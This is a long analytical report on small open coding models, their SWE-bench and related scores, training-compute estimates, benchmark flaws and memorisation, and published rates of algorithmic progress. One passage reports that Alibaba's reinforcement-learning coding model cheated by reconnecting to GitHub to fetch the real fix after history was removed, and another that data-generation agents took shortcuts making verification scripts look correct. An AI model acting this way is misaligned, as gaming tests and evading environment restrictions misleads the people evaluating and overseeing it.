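The French company Mistral AI released Devstral Small, a dense model with 24 billion parameters, in May 2025. *Devstral* (2025), a report by Mistral AI and OpenHands developer All Hands AI, describes a combination of the methods above. The developers recorded sessions in SWE-Gym's environments, fine-tuned the model on a broad selection of them and then on only the best, and finished with reinforcement learning.

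Devstral Small's published score of 46.8 percent is based on up to three attempts per task, but its score after the first attempt was 43.0 percent. The turn limit affected the score more than retries did. The score was 36.8 percent with a limit of 30 turns, 46.8 percent with 50, and no higher with 100.

In July, the developers released an updated version of the same size. They had improved the training sessions and varied the tools and formats in them so that the model would depend less on one harness. Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)* page lists the update at 53.6 percent. If that figure also allows three attempts, and the extra attempts raised the score as much as before, the single-attempt score would be about 50 percent.

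Devstral, an open model with 24 billion parameters, also provides the closest comparison in the same harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably the upgraded version, scored 53.0 percent in OpenHands, according to Yang and colleagues. Devstral came within a few points of that score about nine months later. Its training compute is uncertain because the Devstral report doesn't state the number of training tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, every 10 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

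Alibaba followed at the end of July with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Meta's page lists a score of 51.6 percent for "Qwen3-Coder-32B", which is almost certainly the same model, because Alibaba released no Qwen3-Coder of that size. If it was trained on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for the general Qwen3 models, its pretraining took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain Qwen3-32B.

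### gpt-oss and the effect of thinking longer

OpenAI released two open mixture-of-experts models on 5 August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 117 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters for the larger model, and 21 billion total and 3.6 billion active for the smaller. Users can choose how long the models reason before acting.

| Reasoning level | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
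|---|---|---|
| Low | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Medium | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| High | 60.7% | 62.4% |

The smaller model's score rises by 23 points from the low setting to the high setting, with no further training. Both models score below 49 percent at the low setting and well above that at the high setting.

OpenAI tested the models with its own tools on 477 of the 500 tasks. If the other 23 counted as failures, the scores at the high setting would be 57.9 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 59.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Both would still be well above 49 percent, but neither would match the 62.3 percent that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in February.

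### CWM and its published recipe

Meta released Code World Model, or CWM, in September 2025 as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Its report, *CWM* (2025), gives the number of tokens for each main stage before reinforcement learning. Meta pretrained the model on 8 trillion tokens and then trained it on another 5 trillion that concentrated on code and what code does when it runs. The two stages together come to

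6 × (32 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some of the agent training had moved into the 5-trillion-token stage. That stage included 3 million sessions in which open models from Meta and Alibaba tried to fix bugs. Meta kept the failed sessions too, because it wanted CWM to learn how a computer responds to commands. In a trial with 8-billion-parameter models, adding these sessions raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 18.4 to 22.1 percent.

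Meta also got the model to learn from its own sessions, which Pan and colleagues had tried without success. It applied reinforcement learning to an early version, kept that version's best sessions, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle three times. The score before the final reinforcement learning rose from 30 to 37 to 43 percent.

The finished model scored 53.9 percent with one attempt per task, averaged over four runs. With 16 attempts and tests it wrote itself, it reached 65.8 percent. Meta also tried the model in other harnesses, where its single-attempt scores were much lower.

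| Harness | CWM's score |
|---|---|
| Meta's own, with editing tools | 53.9% |
| Meta's own, command line only | 42.1% |
| OpenHands, up to 128 turns | 42.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent, up to 250 turns | 37.6% |

Meta had trained CWM with the tools in its own harness. In OpenHands, CWM scored about 10 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so whether it had caught up by September 2025 depends on whether each model should be tested in the harness that suits it best. For a regulator worried about what a model can do, the score in the best harness is the relevant one, because anyone who downloads the model can use that harness.

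CWM's last step, reinforcement learning, was also much larger than DeepSWE-Preview's. It used 2,560 H100 chips and later 4,608, most of them to produce attempts for the model to learn from. Pretraining used 2,048. In the first stage, updating the model took at most 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule, about 1 percent of pretraining. This excludes the compute for producing the attempts, which could be considerably more.

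Fine-tuning can also take a lot of compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a general-purpose model, lists about 17,200 chip-hours for fine-tuning, about 35,000 for the further pretraining before it, and 763 for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning's tiny share of the compute in the SWE-Gym and SWE-smith projects therefore may not hold for later models.

### Checking the compute rule against hardware hours

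Readers can test the 6 × N × D rule when a developer publishes parameters, tokens and chip-hours. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives all three for a set of small dense models trained on H100 chips. Dividing the rule's compute estimate by the compute the chips could have done in those hours at top speed gives the share of top speed the training achieved.

| Parameters | Tokens | H100-hours | FLOP by the rule | Implied share of top speed |
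|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 160 billion | 776 | 5.8 × 10^20 | 21% |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 1,536 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 28% |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 3,085 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 26% |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 3,905 | 3.8 × 10^21 | 27% |

These shares are close to the 30 percent that analysts often assume. For dense models of this kind, estimates from chip-hours and from the rule would differ by less than a factor of 1.5.

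CWM provides a check on the attention step, which the rule ignores. Meta's more detailed formula adds 6 × d × L × S FLOP per token, where d is the width of the model, L its number of layers and S the length of the input. During pretraining this comes to

6 × 6,144 × 64 × 8,192 = 1.9 × 10^10 FLOP per token,

a tenth of the 1.9 × 10^11 that the rule already counts. The later stage used documents of up to 131,072 tokens, and for the longest of them attention adds roughly half. Even if every document had been that long, CWM's total would be about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^24. The number of chips is plausible as well. At a quarter of their top speed, 2,048 H100s would need about eight weeks for 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and less with the 8-bit arithmetic that Meta used for part of the work.

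The gpt-oss models are harder to reconcile with the rule. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 30 percent of top speed, that is

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

With 5.1 billion active parameters, the rule would then imply about 74 trillion training tokens, twice the 36 trillion that Alibaba reports for Qwen3. The model card gives the number only as "trillions of tokens". If it was 36 trillion, the compute would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the chips would have averaged about 15 percent of their top speed. That is plausible because mixture-of-experts models often use chips less efficiently than dense ones, and the hours may include some training after pretraining.

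Gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer hours. If its chips ran at 30 percent of top speed, it used about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, both reasonable figures. But gpt-oss-120b has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. To need almost ten times the hours, it must have trained on up to seven times as many tokens, used its chips much less efficiently, or some of both. The compute estimate for gpt-oss-120b could easily be too high by a factor of two, and the estimate for gpt-oss-20b could be off by a similar amount.

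### The models side by side

The table gives single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified where available. The compute figures cover only training before the final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though OpenAI's chip-hours may include some of both.

| Model | Release | Score | Harness | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym 32B | December 2024 | 20.6% | OpenHands | 32 billion | 23.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10^24 |
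| SWE-smith's 32B agent | April 2025 | 40.2% | SWE-agent | 32 billion | 23.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Devstral Small | May 2025 | 43.0% | OpenHands | 24 billion | No figure in the report | Uncertain |
| DeepSWE-Preview | July 2025 | 42.2% | R2E-Gym | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Devstral Small, updated | July 2025 | 53.6%, perhaps with retries | OpenHands | 24 billion | No figure in the report | Uncertain |
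| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | July 2025 | 51.6% | Not stated on Meta's page | 30 billion (3 billion) | 36 trillion, assumed | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | August 2025 | 60.7% of 477 tasks | OpenAI's own | 21 billion (3.6 billion) | "Trillions" | 2.3 × 10^23, from hours |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | August 2025 | 62.4% of 477 tasks | OpenAI's own | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | "Trillions" | 1.1 to 2.3 × 10^24, from hours |
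| CWM | September 2025 | 53.9% | Meta's own | 32 billion | 13 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. CWM passed that model's score of 49 percent with about a fourteenth of the compute, and gpt-oss-20b did so with less than a hundredth. CWM's compute figure is more reliable because Meta published the parameter and token counts, but CWM scores above 49 percent only in Meta's own harness. The much larger reduction for gpt-oss-20b depends on an assumed chip efficiency and on letting the model reason at length.

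## 2026: small open models pass 70 percent, and what the scores show

At the end of summer 2025, the best small open models solved about 60 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, released on 3 February 2026, solved just over 70 percent. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had clearly passed 70 percent less than nine months earlier.

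The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives scores from three harnesses: 70.6 percent in SWE-agent, 71.1 in mini-SWE-agent and 71.3 in OpenHands. Scores usually differ more between harnesses. CWM's varied by 16 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranged from 68.4 to 76.0 percent in Alibaba's own tests.

### How Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next

Alibaba started from Qwen3-Next, a general-purpose model it had already pretrained, and trained it on "trillions of tokens" more in a stage called mid-training. Most of this was ordinary material, such as web pages, pull requests and code in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion of the tokens were whole repositories. Alibaba also raised the number of tokens the model could process at once from 32,768 to 262,144, which let it learn how the files in a project depend on each other. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, an older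 and much larger Alibaba model, rewrote web pages as clean text. In a trial, this step raised the score on EvalPlus, a test of short programs, from 54 to 63 percent.

A smaller part of the training text recorded the 480-billion-parameter model working on programming tasks. SWE-smith, a university project, had produced about 50,000 such tasks in 2025. Alibaba made about 1.66 million, of which 808,000 came from real pull requests and 852,000 had planted bugs. For each real pull request, an agent installed the program and wrote a script that had to tell the broken version from the fixed one. Some agents took shortcuts that made the script look correct when it was not, so Alibaba filtered out such cases and used another agent to remove unclear tasks.

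The large model's sessions came from six harnesses. Training the smaller model on more sessions from one harness improved its performance in that harness, but the benefit carried over poorly to others. Alibaba also had the model write its commands in 21 different formats. With the amount of data held constant, more formats led to higher scores on SWE-bench Verified. Both kinds of variety probably help explain why the finished model scores about the same in all three harnesses.

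After mid-training, Alibaba fine-tuned the model, then made four specialist versions of it: one for web development, one for following the command formats of different coding tools, one for programming questions with a single answer, and one for software engineering. Alibaba trained the software engineering version with reinforcement learning, and its average session grew from 50 to 130 turns. Finally, Alibaba trained a single model on the outputs of all four specialists, a method called distillation.

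The software engineering version also learned to cheat. Alibaba had deleted the later history of each project and its links to GitHub, but the model reconnected to GitHub and looked for the real fix there. Alibaba then blocked every command that combined a repository address with a network tool, and found no effective cheating when it read the sessions afterwards. Alibaba deleted the history and links for the benchmark runs too, but it is unclear from the description of those runs whether it also blocked the network commands.

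Cao and colleagues do not give exact token counts, so the compute estimate needs two assumptions. The first is that Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-Next on between 15 trillion tokens and the 36 trillion that it reports for the Qwen3 family. The second is that "trillions" means 2 to 10 trillion tokens of mid-training. The total is then 17 to 46 trillion, which gives

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

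at the low end and 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP at the high end. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is 60 to 160 times as large. The range for Qwen3-Coder-Next leaves out reinforcement learning, for which Alibaba gives no figure. It also leaves out the training of the 480-billion-parameter teacher, which would have taken 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba trained its 35 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens.

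### Three dense models with 27 billion parameters

Alibaba's Qwen team also released three dense models of the same size during the year. According to the team's release log, Qwen3.5-27B came out on 24 February, Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April and Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August.

Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified (generic score)*, a collection of scores from other sources, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 72.4 percent. That is within two tasks of the 72.7 percent Claude Sonnet 4 scored nine months earlier, but Wizwand does not name the harness.

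Qwen3.6-27B is better documented. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports 77.2 percent in an in-house harness with a command line and file-editing tools, much like Anthropic's simple harness. Noqta's *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B Beats a 397B Model on Coding Benchmarks* compares this with 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Qwen3.6-27B came within 19 tasks of Opus 4.5 and passed GPT-5, which scored 74.9 percent in August 2025. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP but labels that figure speculative.

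For Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen's model card gives no score on SWE-bench Verified. It reports 61.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro and 73.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Noqta's headline compares Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had released in February. Alibaba Cloud reports that the larger model scored 76.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, one point less than Qwen3.6-27B. (Noqta gives 50.9 percent, which is the larger model's score on SWE-bench Pro.) The smaller model's higher score doesn't show that it took less compute to train. It uses all 27 billion of its parameters, while the larger model has 17 billion active parameters, so with the same number of training tokens the smaller model would have taken 1.6 times as much compute.

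The model card for Qwen3.8-27B gives no token count, and neither does Alibaba Cloud's post on Qwen3.6-27B. If Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens as for Qwen3, each model took

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Half as many tokens would mean 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and twice as many would mean 1.2 × 10^25. The upper half of the range is more likely for the later models, because Alibaba may have continued training Qwen3.5 instead of starting again, in which case their totals include the compute used to train Qwen3.5. At the top of the range, training a model with only 27 billion parameters would exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

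Attention adds little to these figures unless the training texts are very long. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers relate every token to all the earlier ones. These layers have 24 attention heads, each 256 numbers wide, for a total width of 6,144. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, the formula that Meta used for CWM gives

6 × 6,144 × 16 × 8,192 = 4.8 × 10^9 FLOP per token,

or 3 percent of what the usual rule already counts. At the full input length of 262,144 tokens, attention would nearly double the compute, but developers usually train on such long inputs only late in the process.

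| Model | Release | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 February | 70.6 to 71.3% | 38.7 to 42.7% | 34.2 to 36.2% (2.0, Terminus-2) | 3.1 to 8.3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24 February | 72.4%, harness not named | No figure | No figure | 2.9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 April | 77.2%, in-house harness | 53.5%, corrected tasks | 59.3% (2.0), 63.4% (2.1) | 2.9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |
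| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August | No figure | 61.7%, corrected tasks, Claude Code | 73.0% (2.1) | 2.9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |

A small dense model can take as much compute to train as a huge mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion. Both figures are close to the middle estimate for the 27-billion-parameter models.

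Epoch AI also puts gpt-oss-120b's training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the upper estimate based on OpenAI's chip-hours. Epoch labels its figure "confident", which means it could be off by a factor of three, so the two estimates are compatible.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, the day before Qwen3.5-27B came out, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were that some tests reject correct solutions and that models have seen some of the tasks and answers during training.

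To check the tests, OpenAI looked at the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, or 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, the tests for a task from the pylint project import a function called get_annotation, a name that never appears in the bug report, so a working fix with any other function name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the task description did not specify. For example, one pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

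In September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent in mini-SWE-agent, above the 83.6 percent that would be the maximum if the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass. The model failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed some hidden requirements from the project's style, and the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. But a model that had memorized the original fix would also pass these tests.

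OpenAI found direct evidence that models had memorized some of the tasks. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. Each model could reproduce the fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash output parts of the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2's reasoning for one solution included the inference that an option the tests required had probably appeared in Django 4.1, which could only have come from training.

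These were all closed frontier models, so memorized answers do not help open models in particular. They probably help later models more than earlier ones, which affects the catch-up rate because the model that matches a score always comes out after the one that first reached it. Its developers have had more time to collect text about the benchmark and to tune their training to similar tasks. Cao and colleagues removed pull requests that overlap with their test sets, but the current versions of the same projects also contain the fixes, and their release notes may describe them.

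Other evaluators have also lost confidence in the test. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed", though it had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark in the same way, it found fewer and milder cases of memorized answers, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Does Qwen3.8-27B beat Claude Opus 4.6?

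Qwen's model card lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 61.7 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and 53.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only six months earlier. The two scores come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show how fast models improved over those six months.

Qwen ran its own model in Claude Code on a version of SWE-bench Pro in which it had corrected "problematic tasks", but it does not list the corrections or say how many it made. The figure for Opus 4.6 is the officially reported score, which does not come from the corrected tasks. Repairing tests that reject good solutions should usually raise scores, and in the CAIS runs, changing the harness alone moved results on this benchmark by 4 to 15 points. The 8.3-point lead is within that range.

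Another reason for doubt is that Qwen reported the same SWE-bench Pro score for Qwen3.6-27B, 53.5 percent, under two different setups. The April announcement lists the in-house harness and a context limit of 200,000 tokens, while the August card lists Claude Code and a limit of 256,000. The two runs may have happened to produce the same score, but Qwen may also have copied the old result into the new table.

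Other tests on the card do not show a general lead.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7% | 53.4% (official score) |
| QwenSWEBench, in-house | 79.0% | 63.8% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0% | 78.2% |

Qwen3.8-27B scores higher than Opus 4.6 on the test that Qwen corrected and the one that Qwen wrote, and trails it by about 5 points on the other two. Even a 5-point gap would be impressive for a model of its size. Qwen3.8-27B probably comes close to Opus 4.6 on short, well-defined programming tasks, but the model card doesn't show that it is better.

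Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Muse Glimmer-30B, a model of similar size, is easier to trust because Qwen says it used the same harness and corrected tasks for both. Muse Glimmer-30B scored 51.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro. Qwen3.8-27B reasons at its highest setting by default. A post called *Bench maxed* on the model's discussion page criticizes this default. As with gpt-oss, part of Qwen3.8-27B's score may come from longer reasoning.

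Cao and colleagues had compared models on more equal terms in February, with Alibaba running all of them itself in the same harnesses. The results depended heavily on the test.

| Test and harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 71.1% | 68.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 70.6% | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 38.7% | 43.0% | 50.2% |
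| SWE-bench Pro, SWE-agent | 42.7% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus-2 | 36.2% | 51.7% | 57.3% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 3 billion active parameters, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, four months after Sonnet 4.5 was released. It was still 4 to 8 points behind on SWE-bench Pro and more than 15 behind on Terminal-Bench, so the SWE-bench Verified result alone doesn't show that it had overtaken Sonnet 4.5 overall. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their model is behind the best closed models on complex, large-scale software work and may need more turns to solve difficult tasks.

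### Fresh tasks

Testing a model on new tasks can show whether training on old ones has inflated its score. SWE-rebench collects recent problems from GitHub and runs each model on them five times. Its February 2026 set has 57 problems from 46 repositories. Some tasks whose tests call a function by a particular name now include that name in the instructions, which avoids the kind of flaw OpenAI found in the pylint task.

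| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not compared here | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4 to 76.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 to 71.3% | 54.4% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 68% | 38.9% |

The two small Qwen models also do well on the fresh tasks. Qwen3.5-27B is about one point, or less than one task, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released only five months earlier. Devstral Small 2, Mistral AI's newer model with 24 billion parameters, does much worse. It trails Qwen3.5-27B by about 4 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 20 on the fresh tasks. Two small models with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified can therefore differ greatly on fresh tasks.

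SWE-rebench has only 57 tasks, so each is worth 1.75 points, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B is fewer than four tasks. A different selection of 57 could easily move any model's score by 6 or 7 points. The gap between the two models would probably change less, since the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

The models also differ in whether their training data could have included these tasks. Alibaba's pretraining data for Qwen3-Coder-Next ended in September 2025, before anyone had written the problems. Qwen3.5-27B came out at the end of February 2026, when most of them were already public. Alibaba probably did not train it on many of them, because developers usually stop collecting text months before a release, but the dates alone do not rule it out.

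Changes to the test set-up also affect these scores. On an earlier set of tasks, from January, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7 percent, according to AI Productivity's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters*. For February, SWE-rebench used new tasks, removed its 80-step limit and made other changes. Both models' scores rose by about 14 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 11 points.

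Without the limit, Qwen3-Coder-Next took 154 turns per problem on average. It used 8.1 million tokens, six times as many as Claude Opus 4.6. Each use therefore offsets part of what it saves in training compute.

### DeepSWE and longer tasks

Epoch AI describes another test on new material, DeepSWE, which is unrelated to the agent DeepSWE-Preview. The company Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects, so models could not have learned them from the projects' code. For each task, Datacurve also wrote a program that checks what the finished software does and accepts any working solution. DeepSWE's *Measuring frontier coding agents* reports that the instructions are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code.

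Qwen3.6-27B came within 4 points of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but it was far behind closed models on this test. Qwen reports a score of 13.3 percent for it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is two months older, scored 30 percent on the leaderboard that DeepSWE (2026) published in June.

The comparison is not exact, because Qwen used Claude Code and the official leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent. The version of the test probably matters less, though it could change a score by several points. Qwen used version 1.1. According to DeepSWE, the grader in that version applies the agent's finished changes to a clean copy of the project instead of checking them where the agent worked. Between the first version and 1.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 32 to 30 percent and GPT-5.4 from 56 to 52, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28 to 37.

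Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 percent in August, three times as much as Qwen3.6-27B and more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over the same four months, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose by only 8 points. Datacurve had put the tasks and the tested models' sessions online by June, so a developer could have trained on them before August, though there is no evidence that Alibaba did. Qwen3.8-27B also improved sharply on other tests with long tasks, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real. For instance, it solved 20.4 percent of Agents' Last Exam, compared with 10.6 percent for Qwen3.6-27B.

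Whether the small model Qwen3.8-27B outscores GPT-5.4, a frontier model from March 2026, depends on the test. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen reports 61.7 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, while CAIS measured 50.5 to 54.7 percent for GPT-5.4. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.4 leads by about 10 points. DeepSWE is harder to train for and spreads models' scores further apart, so its ranking probably better reflects their ability on long tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

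Frontier models have also improved. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists 32 models in November 2026 with scores from 42.2 to 79.0 percent, and the lowest score matches Qwen3.8-27B's.

### How far open models lag on public and private tests

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on this index, on average. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

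That average covers the best open models of any size, and small ones are further behind. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 145 on the index in February 2026. An April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 147, so the small model was at least ten months behind if Epoch AI's estimates are right. Those estimates are quite uncertain, with a range of 141 to 151 for the Qwen model.

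Most benchmarks are public, so anyone can train on their questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, therefore separates nine public benchmarks from eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score levels, usually 5 points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open model R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

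The analysis uses about 110 such gaps. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged for each level whether a missing model would probably have reached it first, and the human analysts overruled some of its decisions. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

The most obvious explanation is that developers of open models train on public test questions, or choose training methods that happen to raise scores on those tests. The analysts think both probably happen. They suspect the gap is even larger in everyday work than on private tests, because big closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from paying users.

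But some of the difference may come from how evaluators run the private tests. To keep their questions secret, they often avoid the developer's own service and run Chinese open models through other hosting companies that promise not to store the data. A faulty set-up there can make a model perform slightly worse, and this is hard to notice. Closed models also had some advantages, such as OpenAI's access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test it paid for. The true gap on private tests may therefore be smaller than 8 to 10 months.

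The analysis is also limited evidence about small coding agents, because it covers open models of all sizes and few of its 17 benchmarks involve programming.

Even so, the private results are good evidence that open models aren't catching up only because of leaked questions. Open models also match old frontier scores on private tests, though later than on public ones. The gap has also changed in much the same way on the two sets of benchmarks, which have no test in common. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The analysts say this agreement suggests the trend is real but does not prove it.

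The dates of the matches in the coding record may therefore be too early. Qwen3.5-27B matched Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Verified after nine months. If public tests understate the lag by four months, as the difference between the two sets of benchmarks suggests, a small open model would have reached Sonnet 4's underlying ability after about 13 months.

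## Published estimates of how fast required compute falls, 2020 to 2026

The coding record covers a few dozen models and one kind of task. Researchers have also estimated how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls across AI in general, and their central estimates range from 1.7-fold to about 60-fold a year. A cap set at a hundredth of the compute that first produced an ability would give a protective period of about nine years at the slowest rate and little more than one year at the fastest. The estimates differ partly because of real uncertainty and partly because the researchers measured different things.

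### Image recognition and text prediction

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, published the best-known early estimate in 2020. They started from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and looked for later networks that matched its accuracy with less training compute. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, which is a fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The estimate covers only one image test and one level of accuracy, and the networks were tiny by today's standards.

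In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of quality halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold fall each year. They used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model relating how well each language model predicts text to its size, training data and date. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. According to Epoch AI, this interval is wider than the one in the original paper because it comes from a later calculation with updated data.

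The estimate covers only pretraining. It excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 7 to 40 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-32B from 23 to 42 percent. Some critics think even the pretraining figure is too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, puts the compute savings from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold in total, or about 30 percent a year, and attributes most of the eight-month halving to older improvements that help more in larger runs.

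The same post checks its view against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post's breakdown, which is a guess, attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to faster code, 5 to better learning algorithms and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of FLOP a run needs, so the fall in compute would be about 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, the same as the AlexNet rate.

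Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. He counts improvements that let a developer reach a given result for less money, including some that only make the hardware run more efficiently. For example, if engineers raise the efficiency of a company's chips from 40 to 60 percent of top speed, the company might record a 1.5-fold improvement, though the training run needs as many FLOP as before. A rate that includes such gains overstates how quickly developers can get under a cap set in FLOP.

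### What a fixed score costs to run

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the price of running a model rather than the compute needed to train it. Their study first appeared in November 2025 and is one of the few to include a coding benchmark. They collected the lowest price per token for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived web pages, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell.

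| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

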